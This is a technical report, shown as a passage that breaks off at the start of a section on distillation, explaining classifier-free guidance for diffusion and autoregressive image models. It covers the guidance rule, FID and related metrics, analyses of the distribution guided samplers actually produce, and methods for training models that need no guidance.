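# Training generative models to reproduce guided sampling without guidance at inference

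## What is guided sampling, and why train a model to do without it?

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) is a technique for sampling from a conditional generative model, which produces images to fit a given class label or text prompt. At every sampling step, the network makes one prediction with the condition and one without it, and the sampler moves beyond the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one. This makes the images sharper and fits them better to the condition, but it also makes them less varied and takes about twice the computation per image. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the technique, and most image generators since then have relied on it. A guidance-free model produces images of the same quality with one prediction per step.

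### Diffusion models and autoregressive models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise. For training, one takes a clean image $x$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The coefficients depend on a time $t$ between 0, when the image is intact, and 1, when almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the condition $c$, and is trained to predict $\epsilon$ with a squared-error loss. Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, so the network cannot recover the exact noise. The prediction with the smallest expected error is the average over all the possibilities, which equals $-\sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid c)$. The gradient is called the score, and it points in the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest.

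To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes it over tens or hundreds of steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes some of it. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. In DiT, a transformer-based diffusion model introduced in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), a 256×256-pixel image with three colour channels becomes a 32×32 grid with four channels.

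An autoregressive image model generates an image as a language model generates text, one token at a time. LlamaGen, introduced by Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, uses nearly the same architecture as the language model Llama. A separate network, the tokenizer, turns an image into a grid of feature vectors and replaces each vector with the index of the closest entry in a codebook of 16,384 entries. These indices are the tokens, and a 256×256 image takes 256 of them. The transformer starts from an embedding of the class or prompt and predicts the tokens row by row. For each position, it outputs a real number, called a logit, for every codebook entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. The sampler then draws a token according to these probabilities.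 Once the grid is complete, a decoder converts it to pixels.

Under an autoregressive model, the exact likelihood of a whole image is the product of its token probabilities. Under a diffusion model, the exact likelihood takes too much computation to be practical, which limits the training methods that suit each kind of model.

### The guidance rule

CFG had a predecessor. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol added to the diffusion score the gradient of an image classifier, so that each step made the image easier to recognise as its class. This needs an extra classifier that can read noisy images. Simpler ideas had failed: scaling up the score, or putting less noise into the sampling process, gives blurry pictures. Ho and Salimans dropped the classifier and used the difference between two predictions of the generative model itself. For a diffusion model the rule is

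$$\epsilon^{s} = \epsilon^{c} + s\,(\epsilon^{c} - \epsilon^{u})$$

where $\epsilon^{c}$ is the conditional noise prediction, $\epsilon^{u}$ the unconditional one, and $s$ the guidance scale. For an autoregressive model the same rule applies to the logits of each token:

$$\ell^{s} = \ell^{c} + s\,(\ell^{c} - \ell^{u})$$

At $s=0$ the sampler uses the ordinary conditional model. When $s>0$ it extrapolates, which is meant to favour images that are much more probable with the condition than without it.

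One network makes both predictions. During training, the code replaces the condition with a fixed "null" token in a random share of the examples and changes nothing else. The null token gives no information about the class, so the network's best prediction for those examples is the average over images of every class, which is the unconditional prediction. Ho and Salimans tested drop probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The two lower rates did about equally well and 0.5 did worse, so the unconditional task seems to need only a small part of the network's capacity. *No Training, No Problem* (Sadat, Kansy and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the normal range.

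To illustrate the rule, suppose a codebook has only three tokens. Tokens A and B are equally likely given the class, but B is common in images of all kinds.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional logit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unconditional logit | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Guided logit, s = 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Probability at s = 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Probability at s = 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
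| Probability at s = 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

A and B have equal conditional logits, but guidance makes A more likely because it is more specific to the class. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a language model more conservative, divides all the conditional logits by a number below 1. That would suppress C but leave A and B equally likely, because it doesn't use the unconditional logits.

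### Three ways to write the scale

Papers differ on whether a guidance scale of 0 or 1 means no guidance. Ho and Salimans write the rule as $(1+w)$ times the conditional prediction minus $w$ times the unconditional one, so their $w$ is $s$. The $w$ in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (Meng, Rombach and colleagues, 2022) and the $g$ in *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (2024) are also $s$. Peebles and Xie, Sun and colleagues, and Sadat and colleagues start from the unconditional prediction and add $1+s$ times the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. Their scale is this multiple, so a value of 1 means no guidance, and a DiT result labelled "cfg=1.5" has $s=0.5$. *Visual Generation Without Guidance* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses $s$ in its formulas, but its network takes $\beta = 1/(1+s)$ as input, a "pseudo-temperature" that falls from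 1 towards 0 as guidance grows.

| Convention | No guidance | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 + s | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| β = 1/(1 + s) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All scales from here on are values of $s$.

### How researchers measure image quality

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images, usually 50,000, with real ones. A pretrained classifier called Inception converts each image into a feature vector. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of these vectors in the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$), the distance is

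$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. Poor image quality and lack of variety both raise FID, and you can't tell from the score alone which is the problem. A model that only copied its training images would score very well. Small implementation details also change FID, as both Peebles and Xie and Sadat et al. warn, so a difference of a few hundredths between two papers means little.

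The Inception Score (IS) uses the same classifier's label probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. It is the exponential of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p(y \mid x)$ for each image and the average of $p(y \mid x)$ over all generated images. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. A high score requires confident labels for individual images and a wide spread of labels across the set. The calculation uses no real images, and a generator that repeated one flawless picture per class would come close to the maximum score. IS also rewards images that a classifier can label confidently, and guidance tends to produce such images, so a rise in IS under guidance is weak evidence that the images look better.

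Precision is the share of generated images whose feature vectors lie close to those of real images. It doesn't measure variety, so a generator that repeated one convincing picture 50,000 times would score perfectly. Recall is the share of real images whose feature vectors lie close to those of generated images. A generator can cover the real images well, and so have high recall, while also producing many bad images. None of the four measures shows whether an image fits the label or prompt the user gave.

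### What guidance buys

Peebles and Xie report all four measures for their largest model, DiT-XL/2, on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels.

| s | FID | IS | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.62 | 121.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 3.22 | 201.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 278.24 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Guidance cuts FID by three quarters without changing the network's weights, but recall also drops, from 0.67 to 0.57. Peebles and Xie guided only three of the four latent channels, so the scale needs a small correction. When they guided all four, they got an FID of 2.20 at $s=0.375$. Chen and colleagues evaluated the same model themselves and measured a drop in FID from 9.34 to 2.11. A fair comparison with their own method has to use those two numbers.

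Increasing guidance improves FID only up to a point. In the experiments of Ho and Salimans on 128×128 images with 256 sampling steps, FID fell from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at $s=0.3$, then rose to 7.86 at $s=1$ and 21.53 at $s=4$. IS rose throughout, from 82 to 421. Autoregressive models behave similarly. For the largest LlamaGen, Sun and colleagues found the best FID, 2.18, at $s=0.65$. At $s=1$, precision was higher (0.84 against 0.81), but recall dropped from 0.58 to 0.54 and FID rose to 2.81.

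The benefit of guidance varies by model. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it, also on ImageNet at 256×256. Guidance still lowers FID by a quarter, but the unguided model already beats the guided DiT. A method that closes DiT's seven-point gap can therefore improve a newer model much less, at least on this benchmark.

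### Why remove it

The most obvious reason to train a model to do without guidance is to reduce computation. A guided sampler evaluates the network twice at every step, and Meng and colleagues say that generating one image takes tens to hundreds of these double evaluations. Ho and Salimans had already noticed that this affects comparisons between models. Their guided model with 128 steps needs about as many evaluations as a classifier-guided model with 256, and in that comparison its best FID was slightly worse, at 3.02 against 2.97.

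Guidance also complicates further training. Developers often want to distil a finished diffusion model, by training a second network to reproduce its results in far fewer steps, or to tune it with reinforcement learning from human preferences. In both cases, the training algorithm has to account for outputs that combine two predictions using an adjustable scale. *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes two common approaches, feeding the scale to the student as an extra input or discarding it. It also reports that sampling paths grow more complex as the scale rises, which makes them harder to compress. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023) trains its one-step generator at a single fixed scale, so the user can no longer adjust it.

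The third motive comes from language models, which seldom use guided sampling. They generate text with a single network, which developers improve by fine-tuning. In *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) object that guidance makes autoregressive models treat images and text differently, when these models are supposed to handle both alike. A joint model with CFG must make two passes for image tokens and one for text tokens. Teaching it the unconditional prediction also requires masking the text prompt, which removes text the model could have learned from at the same time. This objection is more about design than image quality, and it matters little for a system that only makes pictures.

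### Three approaches

Guidance distillation trains a student model to reproduce, in one pass, the guided prediction $(1+s)\epsilon^{c} - s\epsilon^{u}$ of an already trained teacher on noisy training images. Meng and colleagues give the student the guidance scale $s$ as an input, so that users can still adjust it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, presents this as the first stage of a pipeline whose second stage cuts the number of steps. According to *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025), both Black Forest Labs and Stability AI have released distilled models that take the guidance scale as an extra input.

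Other methods fit the guided model directly from data, with no finished teacher. In Guidance-Free Training (GFT), the method of *Visual Generation Without Guidance*, the starting point is the CFG rule solved for the conditional prediction:

$$\epsilon^{c} = \frac{1}{1+s}\,\epsilon^{s} + \frac{s}{1+s}\,\epsilon^{u}$$

Ordinary training data are enough to fit the left-hand side, so one can train the mixture on the right with the usual loss and keep $\epsilon^{s}$ as the sampler. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* instead proposes model-guidance (MG), which adds the model's own guidance offset to the training target.

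GFT relies on a stop-gradient. Training changes each weight according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, and a stop-gradient makes the software treat one quantity in the loss as a constant when it computes those derivatives. In the loss $(a + b - y)^2$ with a stop-gradient on $b$, the value of $b$ still affects the error, but this term only corrects the weights that produce $a$. GFT puts the stop-gradient on $\epsilon^{u}$ in the mixture. The extra unconditional pass then needs almost no additional memory and makes each update 19% slower than in CFG training. Without the stop-gradient, it would take as many resources as doubling the batch.

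Condition Contrastive Alignment (CCA), proposed by Chen, Su and colleagues, fine-tunes a pretrained model on images paired with their own labels and on mismatched pairs made by shuffling the labels within a batch. The loss raises the likelihood of an image under its own label, relative to a frozen copy of the pretrained model, and lowers it under a wrong label. It resembles the losses that developers use to align language models with human preferences, but it requires no human judgments. Because CCA needs the likelihood of an image, it works only for models that predict tokens, whereas GFT also works for diffusion models.

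## What distribution does guidance aim at, and does the sampler reach it?

A guidance-free model has to learn some distribution over images, and the guidance rule doesn't specify which one. Guided sampling is usually described as drawing from the conditional distribution reweighted towards images typical of the condition, but several analyses since 2024 have shown that diffusion samplers generally produce a different distribution. A short calculation shows the same for models that generate an image token by token. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching* (2026) still introduces CFG with the usual description, though it adds that the real dynamics are more nuanced.

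### The tilted target

Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability of an image $x$ given the condition $c$, and $p(x)$ its probability over all conditions together. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the image is with the condition than without it. The tilted target multiplies the conditional distribution by this ratio, raised to the power of the guidance scale:

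$$p_s(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p(x \mid c) \left( \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} \right)^{s}$$

The normaliser $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$Z(c) = \int p(x \mid c) \left( \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} \right)^{s} dx$$

$Z(c)$ is the average of the ratio's $s$-th power over images drawn from $p(x \mid c)$. Practical methods avoid calculating it exactly because that would require covering every possible image. It equals 1 without guidance and never decreases as $s$ grows. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) writes its logarithm as $s$ times a divergence between $p(x \mid c)$ and $p(x)$, so $Z(c)$ is large for conditions whose images look unlike the rest of the data.

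Because $Z(c)$ doesn't depend on $x$, it drops out of the score:

$$\nabla_x \log p_s(x \mid c) = (1+s)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) - s\,\nabla_x \log p(x)$$

This is the CFG rule with scores in place of noise predictions, so on clean images the rule gives exactly the score of the tilted target. But a diffusion sampler applies the rule to noisy images at nearly every step, and there the two are no longer equal.

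Bayes' rule gives the likelihood ratio a second form:

$$\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} = \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability a perfect classifier would assign to label $c$ given the image, and $p(c)$ is the label's overall frequency. Because $p(c)$ does not depend on $x$, the tilted target is proportional to $p(x \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)^s$. An image gains weight only by being easy to recognise as its class, and the formula has no term for sharpness or composition. The logarithm of the ratio can also serve as a reward, which connects guidance to preference tuning. Ho and Salimans plotted such densities for three Gaussian classes in the plane. As $s$ increases, each class loses its Gaussian shape and its mass moves away from the other two.

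### How much the tilt can change

A probability can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed $1/p(c)$. In a dataset with 1,000 equally frequent classes, the limit is 1,000. If the perfect classifier gives a photograph a 99% probability of belonging to class $c$, the photograph's ratio is 990. An ambiguous photograph at 50% has a ratio of 500. The tilt weights the first photograph about twice as heavily as the second at $s=1$, and about eight times as heavily at $s=3$.

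For text prompts, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters, because any particular long prompt is extremely rare. The tilt can also have a larger effect, because a picture of a dog on a beach fits thousands of prompts, and $p(c \mid x)$ can differ greatly between two pictures that fit the same prompt.

If no image could belong to two classes, $p(c \mid x)$ would be 1 for every image of class $c$. The likelihood ratio would then be $1/p(c)$ everywhere in the class, and the normaliser would cancel it, so the tilted target would be $p(x \mid c)$ at every guidance scale. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, use this case to show that guided sampling does something other than tilting, because in their simulations the samples still move when the scale increases.

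When classes partly overlap, the images that only one class can produce keep their weights relative to each other. Guidance multiplies the weight of an image that several classes share by $p(c \mid x)^s$, which is less than 1. He et al. show that as $s$ goes to infinity, the shared images disappear, while the distribution over the unshared ones keeps its shape.

Most photographs in ImageNet are easy to assign to a class, so an exact tilt should change the distribution very little. At $s=0.5$, an image with $p(c \mid x) = 0.9$ loses only 5% of its weight relative to one with $p(c \mid x) = 1$. Yet guidance at that scale cut DiT's FID by three quarters, far more than the exact tilt can explain on its own.

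### What guidance corrects

The bound on the likelihood ratio holds for exact probabilities, but a trained network only approximates them. Its conditional and unconditional predictions may not match any single joint distribution of images and labels. Ho and Salimans note that an unconstrained network's output need not be the gradient of any function. In that case, no classifier corresponds to the difference between the two predictions, and the learned scores do not define a tilted density.

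In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) trace the gain in image quality to these errors. They trained a small diffusion model on two classes of points that lie on a thin, branching shape in the plane. Without guidance, many samples landed off the shape, which would correspond to broken images. They argue that this happens because training penalises a model heavily for giving too little probability to any training example, so a network of limited capacity spreads its probability too widely.

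The unconditional prediction is harder to learn because it must cover all classes, and it typically gets only a small share of the training, so it spreads even more widely. On ImageNet at 512×512, one network that Karras and colleagues used has an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without. As a point moves away from the real data, the learned conditional density falls faster than the unconditional one, so their ratio falls too. Guidance therefore pushes the point back towards the data even when its class is clear.

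To test this, Karras and colleagues replaced the unconditional network with a smaller, less trained version of the conditional one. Both networks receive the label, so if both were exact they would agree and guidance would have no effect. This method, which they call autoguidance, reached an FID of 1.25 at 512×512 and 1.01 at 64×64, both records at the time. In a more controlled experiment, they damaged a good network with dropout, which switches off some of its units at random. Its FID was 4.98 with 5% dropout and 15.00 with 10%. Guiding the 5% version with the 10% version, at $s=1.25$, brought the FID to 2.55, nearly identical to the undamaged network's 2.56.

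This is strong evidence that guidance can repair model errors, because the experimenters introduced the error themselves and knew what a full repair would look like. The repair works only if both networks make the same kind of errors and the guiding network's errors are larger. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) gets the weaker prediction from the main network by turning on dropout, so it needs no second network, but it still evaluates the network twice per step.

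Autoguidance also helps to separate CFG's gain in quality from its loss of variety. In the branching example, both methods removed the stray points, but CFG also left entire branches empty, while autoguidance did not systematically drop any part of the class. The loss of variety under CFG therefore seems to come mostly from comparing predictions with and without the label, and much of the gain in quality from comparing a better model with a worse one. Simply lengthening the score vectors, which resembles lowering the temperature, also concentrated the points but emptied the outer branches.

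Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, put more emphasis on where classes meet. They trained diffusion models on two narrow clusters of numbers around −1 and 1. Sampling paths were nearly straight without guidance, but at $s=1.5$ they bent sharply away from zero, the boundary between the clusters. They also guided one unconditional model with two different classifiers and got entirely different paths, so a poor classifier can ruin the result. They argue that guidance helps by avoiding regions where classes mix and the condition is hard to learn. This explanation fits the account of Karras and colleagues, because a region between classes is one place where a model is likely to be wrong. But it can't explain autoguidance, which improves images without comparing classes.

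People may also simply prefer the distorted distribution. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) split the benefit of guidance into two parts. Even with perfect scores and infinitely small steps, guidance may produce images that look better than the real data, for instance because many web photographs are cluttered. It may also narrow the gap between this ideal sampler and the actual one. They think both probably happen. They illustrate the second with a conditional distribution that has one dominant cluster. A small network learns the scores more accurately near this cluster. At $s=2$, samples from both the exact and the learned scores concentrate there, so errors elsewhere matter less.

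### Noising and tilting in the wrong order

The tilted target would be within reach of an ordinary diffusion sampler if the sampler had the right score at every noise level. Write $N_t[p]$ for the distribution that results from adding noise to samples of $p$ up to time $t$. The sampler needs the score of the tilted target after noising. CFG instead noises the conditional and unconditional distributions separately and tilts the results. Apart from normalisation,

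$$N_t\big[p(x \mid c)\big]^{1+s}\, N_t\big[p(x)\big]^{-s} \;\neq\; N_t\big[p(x \mid c)^{1+s}\, p(x)^{-s}\big]$$

Adding noise averages the density around each point, and tilting raises densities to powers. The order matters because averaging after taking a power generally gives a different result from averaging first. The two orders give the same density at $t=0$ and generally different densities at every later time. Karras and colleagues, Bradley and Nakkiran, and Chidambaram and colleagues all make this point, and the last two cite earlier papers that made it informally.

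Non-overlapping classes show what goes wrong. Two classes of clean images may have nothing in common, but enough noise makes them overlap. Let $c'$ be the other of two classes, and let $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ be the amounts of image and noise at time $t$. Guidance then adds the following term to the conditional score, as one can derive from an identity of Chidambaram and colleagues:

$$\frac{s\,\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\; p_t(c' \mid x_t)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t, c] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t, c']\Big)$$

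Each expectation is the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, given a class. The term points from the wrong class's average to the right one's, and its size depends on how plausible the wrong class still is. Late in sampling, when the class is obvious, $p_t(c' \mid x_t)$ is nearly zero and guidance has almost no effect. Early in sampling, the classes look alike and guidance has a strong effect, even though the exact tilt would not change this distribution.

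### A Gaussian example

Bradley and Nakkiran found a case simple enough to solve exactly. The data are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0, whose variance is 1 given the condition and 2 without it. For $s=2$, the tilted target is also Gaussian. Its inverse variance is $3 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$, so its variance is 0.5.

Let the noise at time $t$ have variance $t$. The noisy conditional data then have variance $1+t$, and the noisy unconditional data $2+t$. The guided score and the score that would lead to the tilted target are

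$$-x\left(\frac{3}{1+t} - \frac{2}{2+t}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{x}{0.5+t}$$

At $t=0$, the guided score and the correct score both equal $-2x$. At $t=1$, the guided score is $-0.83x$ and the correct score is $-0.67x$. The guided score pulls samples towards zero too strongly at every noise level $t>0$, and the excess accumulates during sampling.

A deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise on the way from $t=T$ back to 0. The variance $v$ of its samples follows

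$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v\left(\frac{3}{1+t} - \frac{2}{2+t}\right), \qquad v(t) = C\,\frac{(1+t)^3}{(2+t)^2}$$

Sampling begins at a very large $T$ with variance $T$, which fixes $C=1$. At $t=0$ the variance is $1/4$, half that of the tilted target.

A stochastic sampler moves twice as far along the score and adds fresh noise at every step. Its variance follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2v\left(\frac{3}{1+t} - \frac{2}{2+t}\right) - 1, \qquad v(0) = \frac{1}{16}\int_0^\infty \frac{(2+t)^4}{(1+t)^6}\,dt$$

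The substitution $y = (2+t)/(1+t)$ turns the integral into that of $y^4$ from 1 to 2, which is 31/5. The final variance is $31/80 = 0.3875$. The same steps work for any scale:

| s | Tilted target, 2/(s + 2) | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler, 2⁻ˢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.3875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

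The stochastic sampler's variance is $(2 - 2^{-2s})/(2s+1)$, which for large $s$ is about half the variance of the tilted target. Bradley and Nakkiran give the factor as "about twice" in their text, which contradicts their own formulas. The deterministic sampler's variance shrinks exponentially in $s$. At $s=2$ it already equals the variance of the tilted target at $s=6$.

The two kinds of sampler produce the same distribution without guidance but different distributions with it, so "the guided output" is well defined only for a given sampler. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers' outputs look similar in practice, but leave the reason open. In a simulation with three clusters, the outputs were more similar when the clusters were wider.

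The paper's main theorem explains part of the stochastic result. In the limit of infinitely small steps, each step of the stochastic guided sampler is the sum of an ordinary deterministic denoising step for $p(x \mid c)$ and a step of Langevin dynamics, which moves samples along a score and adds noise so that they gradually settle into a chosen distribution. Here that distribution is the tilted one at the current noise level, but with scale $2s$ instead of $s$. In the example, the tilted target with scale $2s$ has variance 0.33, but the sampler reaches 0.3875 because one Langevin step per noise level isn't enough for the samples to settle.

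### When the classes are far apart

The Gaussian example does not rule out that CFG samples from the tilted target at some other scale, because all its distributions are bell curves around zero. A second example from Bradley and Nakkiran does rule this out. It has two classes with variance 1 and means at −3 and 3, far enough apart that tilting hardly changes them. With exact scores, both samplers shifted the mean. The deterministic sampler's output was also lopsided, so no choice of scale would make the tilted target match it.

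Chidambaram and colleagues analysed the deterministic sampler for two classes on separate intervals, $[a_1, a_2]$ and its mirror image below zero. They proved that, as $s$ grows, nearly all samples end up close to $a_2$, the edge farthest from the other class. Guidance first drives a sample past the interval. Once the sample's class is clear, the extra push fades and the sample moves back, but sampling is almost over by the time it reaches $a_2$, so it stays there. The samples become extreme examples of their class, even though the classifier assigns the same class probability to every point in the interval.

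The theorem is of little use at practical guidance scales, because its formal version requires $\ln s$ to be at least 1,024 times $\ln \ln s$, which no such scale comes near satisfying. The evidence at those scales comes from simulations, in which samples visibly crowd towards the far edge.

Chidambaram and colleagues also treat two overlapping Gaussian classes with means 1 and −1 and variance 1. With a large enough scale, almost all guided samples for the upper class lie above $\sqrt{s}$. The tilted target moves much more slowly. Its peak grows roughly with the logarithm of $s$ and is at about 2.5 when $s=100$, where $\sqrt{s}$ is 10. (The comparison with the tilted target is an original calculation.)

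The detour past the data also helps explain why very strong guidance spoils images. The network has seen few training examples far from the data, so its errors there barely affect the training loss. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any nonzero average error, there are distributions and networks for which strong enough guidance sends almost all samples outside the data and leaves them there. They suggest choosing the largest guidance scale at which the sampling path doesn't swing out and come back.

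Later work finds similar distortion in less restricted settings. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) compares guided samples with samples from the tilted target and finds that the guided samples form tighter clouds that are farther apart. At large guidance scales, some guided samples land where the original data have low probability. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extends the theory to many dimensions and more than two classes. However, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, cite a proof by Pavasovic and colleagues that guided sampling recovers $p(x \mid c)$ itself as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. DiT's latent images have 4,096 numbers each, so one-dimensional examples may exaggerate the distortion.

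### An exact formula, and samplers that correct the error

Jiang and Ma also derived an expression for the distribution that the deterministic sampler produces. In the notation used here it is

$$\frac{1}{Z'}\; p(x \mid c)^{1+s}\, p(x)^{-s}\, \exp\left(-\frac{s(1+s)}{2}\int g^2(t)\,\big\lVert \nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p_t(x_t) \big\rVert^2 dt\right)$$

The first part is the tilted target. The exponential is a penalty that accumulates along the path $x_t$ the sampler took to $x$, and $g^2(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. An image loses probability if its path went through regions where the conditional and unconditional scores differed greatly. Strictly, the formula describes samples with a small amount of noise remaining, because the score can become infinite at zero noise.

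The penalty can be calculated by hand in the Gaussian example (this check is original to this report). At $s=2$, the tilted target is proportional to $e^{-x^2}$. The integral is $x^2/3$ and the factor in front of it is 3, so the penalty contributes another factor of $e^{-x^2}$. The product, $e^{-2x^2}$, has variance 0.25, which agrees with Bradley and Nakkiran.

The penalty disappears without guidance, and it has no effect if the two scores differ by the same vector everywhere. Otherwise, evaluating it requires the entire path, so the formula is exact but gives no simple density that a model could learn directly. Jiang and Ma confirmed the formula in simulations with exact scores. Because the noisiest steps dominate the penalty when the guidance scale is constant, they then used the formula to design a scale that varies over time. Their schedule reduced oversaturated colours at strong guidance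 in three versions of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. That supports the schedule more than the formula, since real networks have errors that the formula leaves out.

A sampler can correct for the discrepancy with extra computation. Jiang and Ma show that the noised-then-tilted densities satisfy the usual diffusion equation plus a term that creates probability in some places and removes it in others. Moving samples around can't reproduce this term, but a sampler can run many samples in parallel, weight them to account for the term, and copy or discard them according to their weights. The Feynman–Kac correctors of Skreta and colleagues, which Jiang and Ma cite, use this idea to sample from products of distributions.

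Bradley and Nakkiran describe another method, in which the sampler follows each ordinary denoising step with several Langevin steps towards the tilted density at that noise level, using the scale $s$ that the user wants. With enough Langevin steps, the result should approach the tilted target. In their trials with Stable Diffusion XL, more Langevin steps tended to improve image quality, and a larger scale tended to improve the match with the prompt. Enough Langevin steps sometimes gave good images without guidance, which suggests that guidance partly corrects sampling error. The comparison is visual and covers only a few prompts. The trials used 1,000 denoising steps, plus additional network evaluations for the Langevin steps.

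The exact tilted target may not be the right one to aim for. When the classes are well separated and the model is perfect, this target is the same as the unguided distribution. Users choose guidance for the images it produces, and at moderate guidance scales, part of those images' appeal may come from distortions that an exact sampler would remove.

### Guidance one token at a time

Autoregressive models involve no noise, but they miss the tilted target for a different reason. The softmax normalises the guided logits of each token before the model goes on to the next. Let $x_{<k}$ stand for the tokens before position $k$. The normaliser at that position is

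$$z_k(x_{<k}) = \sum_{x_k} p(x_k \mid x_{<k}, c)^{1+s}\; p(x_k \mid x_{<k})^{-s}$$

The tilted target for a whole image has a single normaliser $Z(c)$. Token-wise CFG divides by a product of per-token normalisers, $z_1 z_2 \cdots z_n$, which depends on the tokens sampled along the way. The tilted target therefore gives an image $z_1 z_2 \cdots z_n / Z(c)$ times the probability that token-wise CFG gives it.

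The following example doesn't come from the literature. An "image" has two tokens. The first is A or B with equal probability, with or without the condition. After A, the second token is C with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1 given the condition. Without the condition, each has probability 0.5. After B, C and D are equally likely with or without the condition. The guidance scale is $s=1$.

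| Sequence | With condition | Without | Likelihood ratio | Tilted target | Token-wise CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| A, D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| B, C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.189 | 0.250 |
| B, D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.189 | 0.250 |

In the tilted target, the first token is A with probability 0.62. Under token-wise CFG the probability is 0.50, because the conditional and unconditional logits agree at the first position and guidance has no difference to amplify. Choosing A makes a highly characteristic image possible, but the logits reflect this only at the second position. The normaliser there is 1.64 after A and 1 after B, and dividing by it removes the advantage A should have had. Given the first token, both distributions assign the same probabilities to the second.

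Guidance tilts the distribution too little here, but too much in the Gaussian example. LlamaGen uses 256 tokens per image, so the discrepancy can build up over many positions. The discrepancy also means that a network trained to match guided logits has a different target from one trained on the likelihood ratio of entire images.

He and colleagues proved a similar result for masked discrete diffusion, in which the sampler starts with every token hidden and reveals them in random order. They assumed perfect scores and infinitely small steps. With a single token, guided sampling gives exactly the tilted target at any scale, and guidance only speeds up the process by a factor of $Z(c)$. With two tokens, the output generally differs from the tilted target.

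Another original calculation applies their transition rates to the two-token example. The sampler reveals the second position first in 54% of cases. The preference for C then takes effect immediately, and A follows with probability 0.65. If the sampler starts with the first position, A has probability 0.50, as in the autoregressive model. Overall, the first token is A with probability 0.58, between the values for token-wise CFG and the tilted target.

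## How is a guided sampler distilled into a single network?

Guidance distillation trains a student to return the guided prediction in a single pass. The student is trained to match the guided output, including where that output departs from the tilted target. The sampler doesn't change. Meng and colleagues introduced the method as the first of two stages, the second of which cuts the number of sampling steps.

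### Copying the combined prediction

The teacher is the finished model, and its weights stay fixed. Meng and colleagues write the method in terms of the predicted clean image $\hat{x}$ instead of the predicted noise. Each determines the other, since $\hat{x} = (x_t - \sigma_t \hat{\epsilon})/\alpha_t$. The guidance rule keeps its form because its coefficients add up to one:

$$\hat{x}^{s} = (1+s)\,\hat{x}^{c} - s\,\hat{x}^{u}$$

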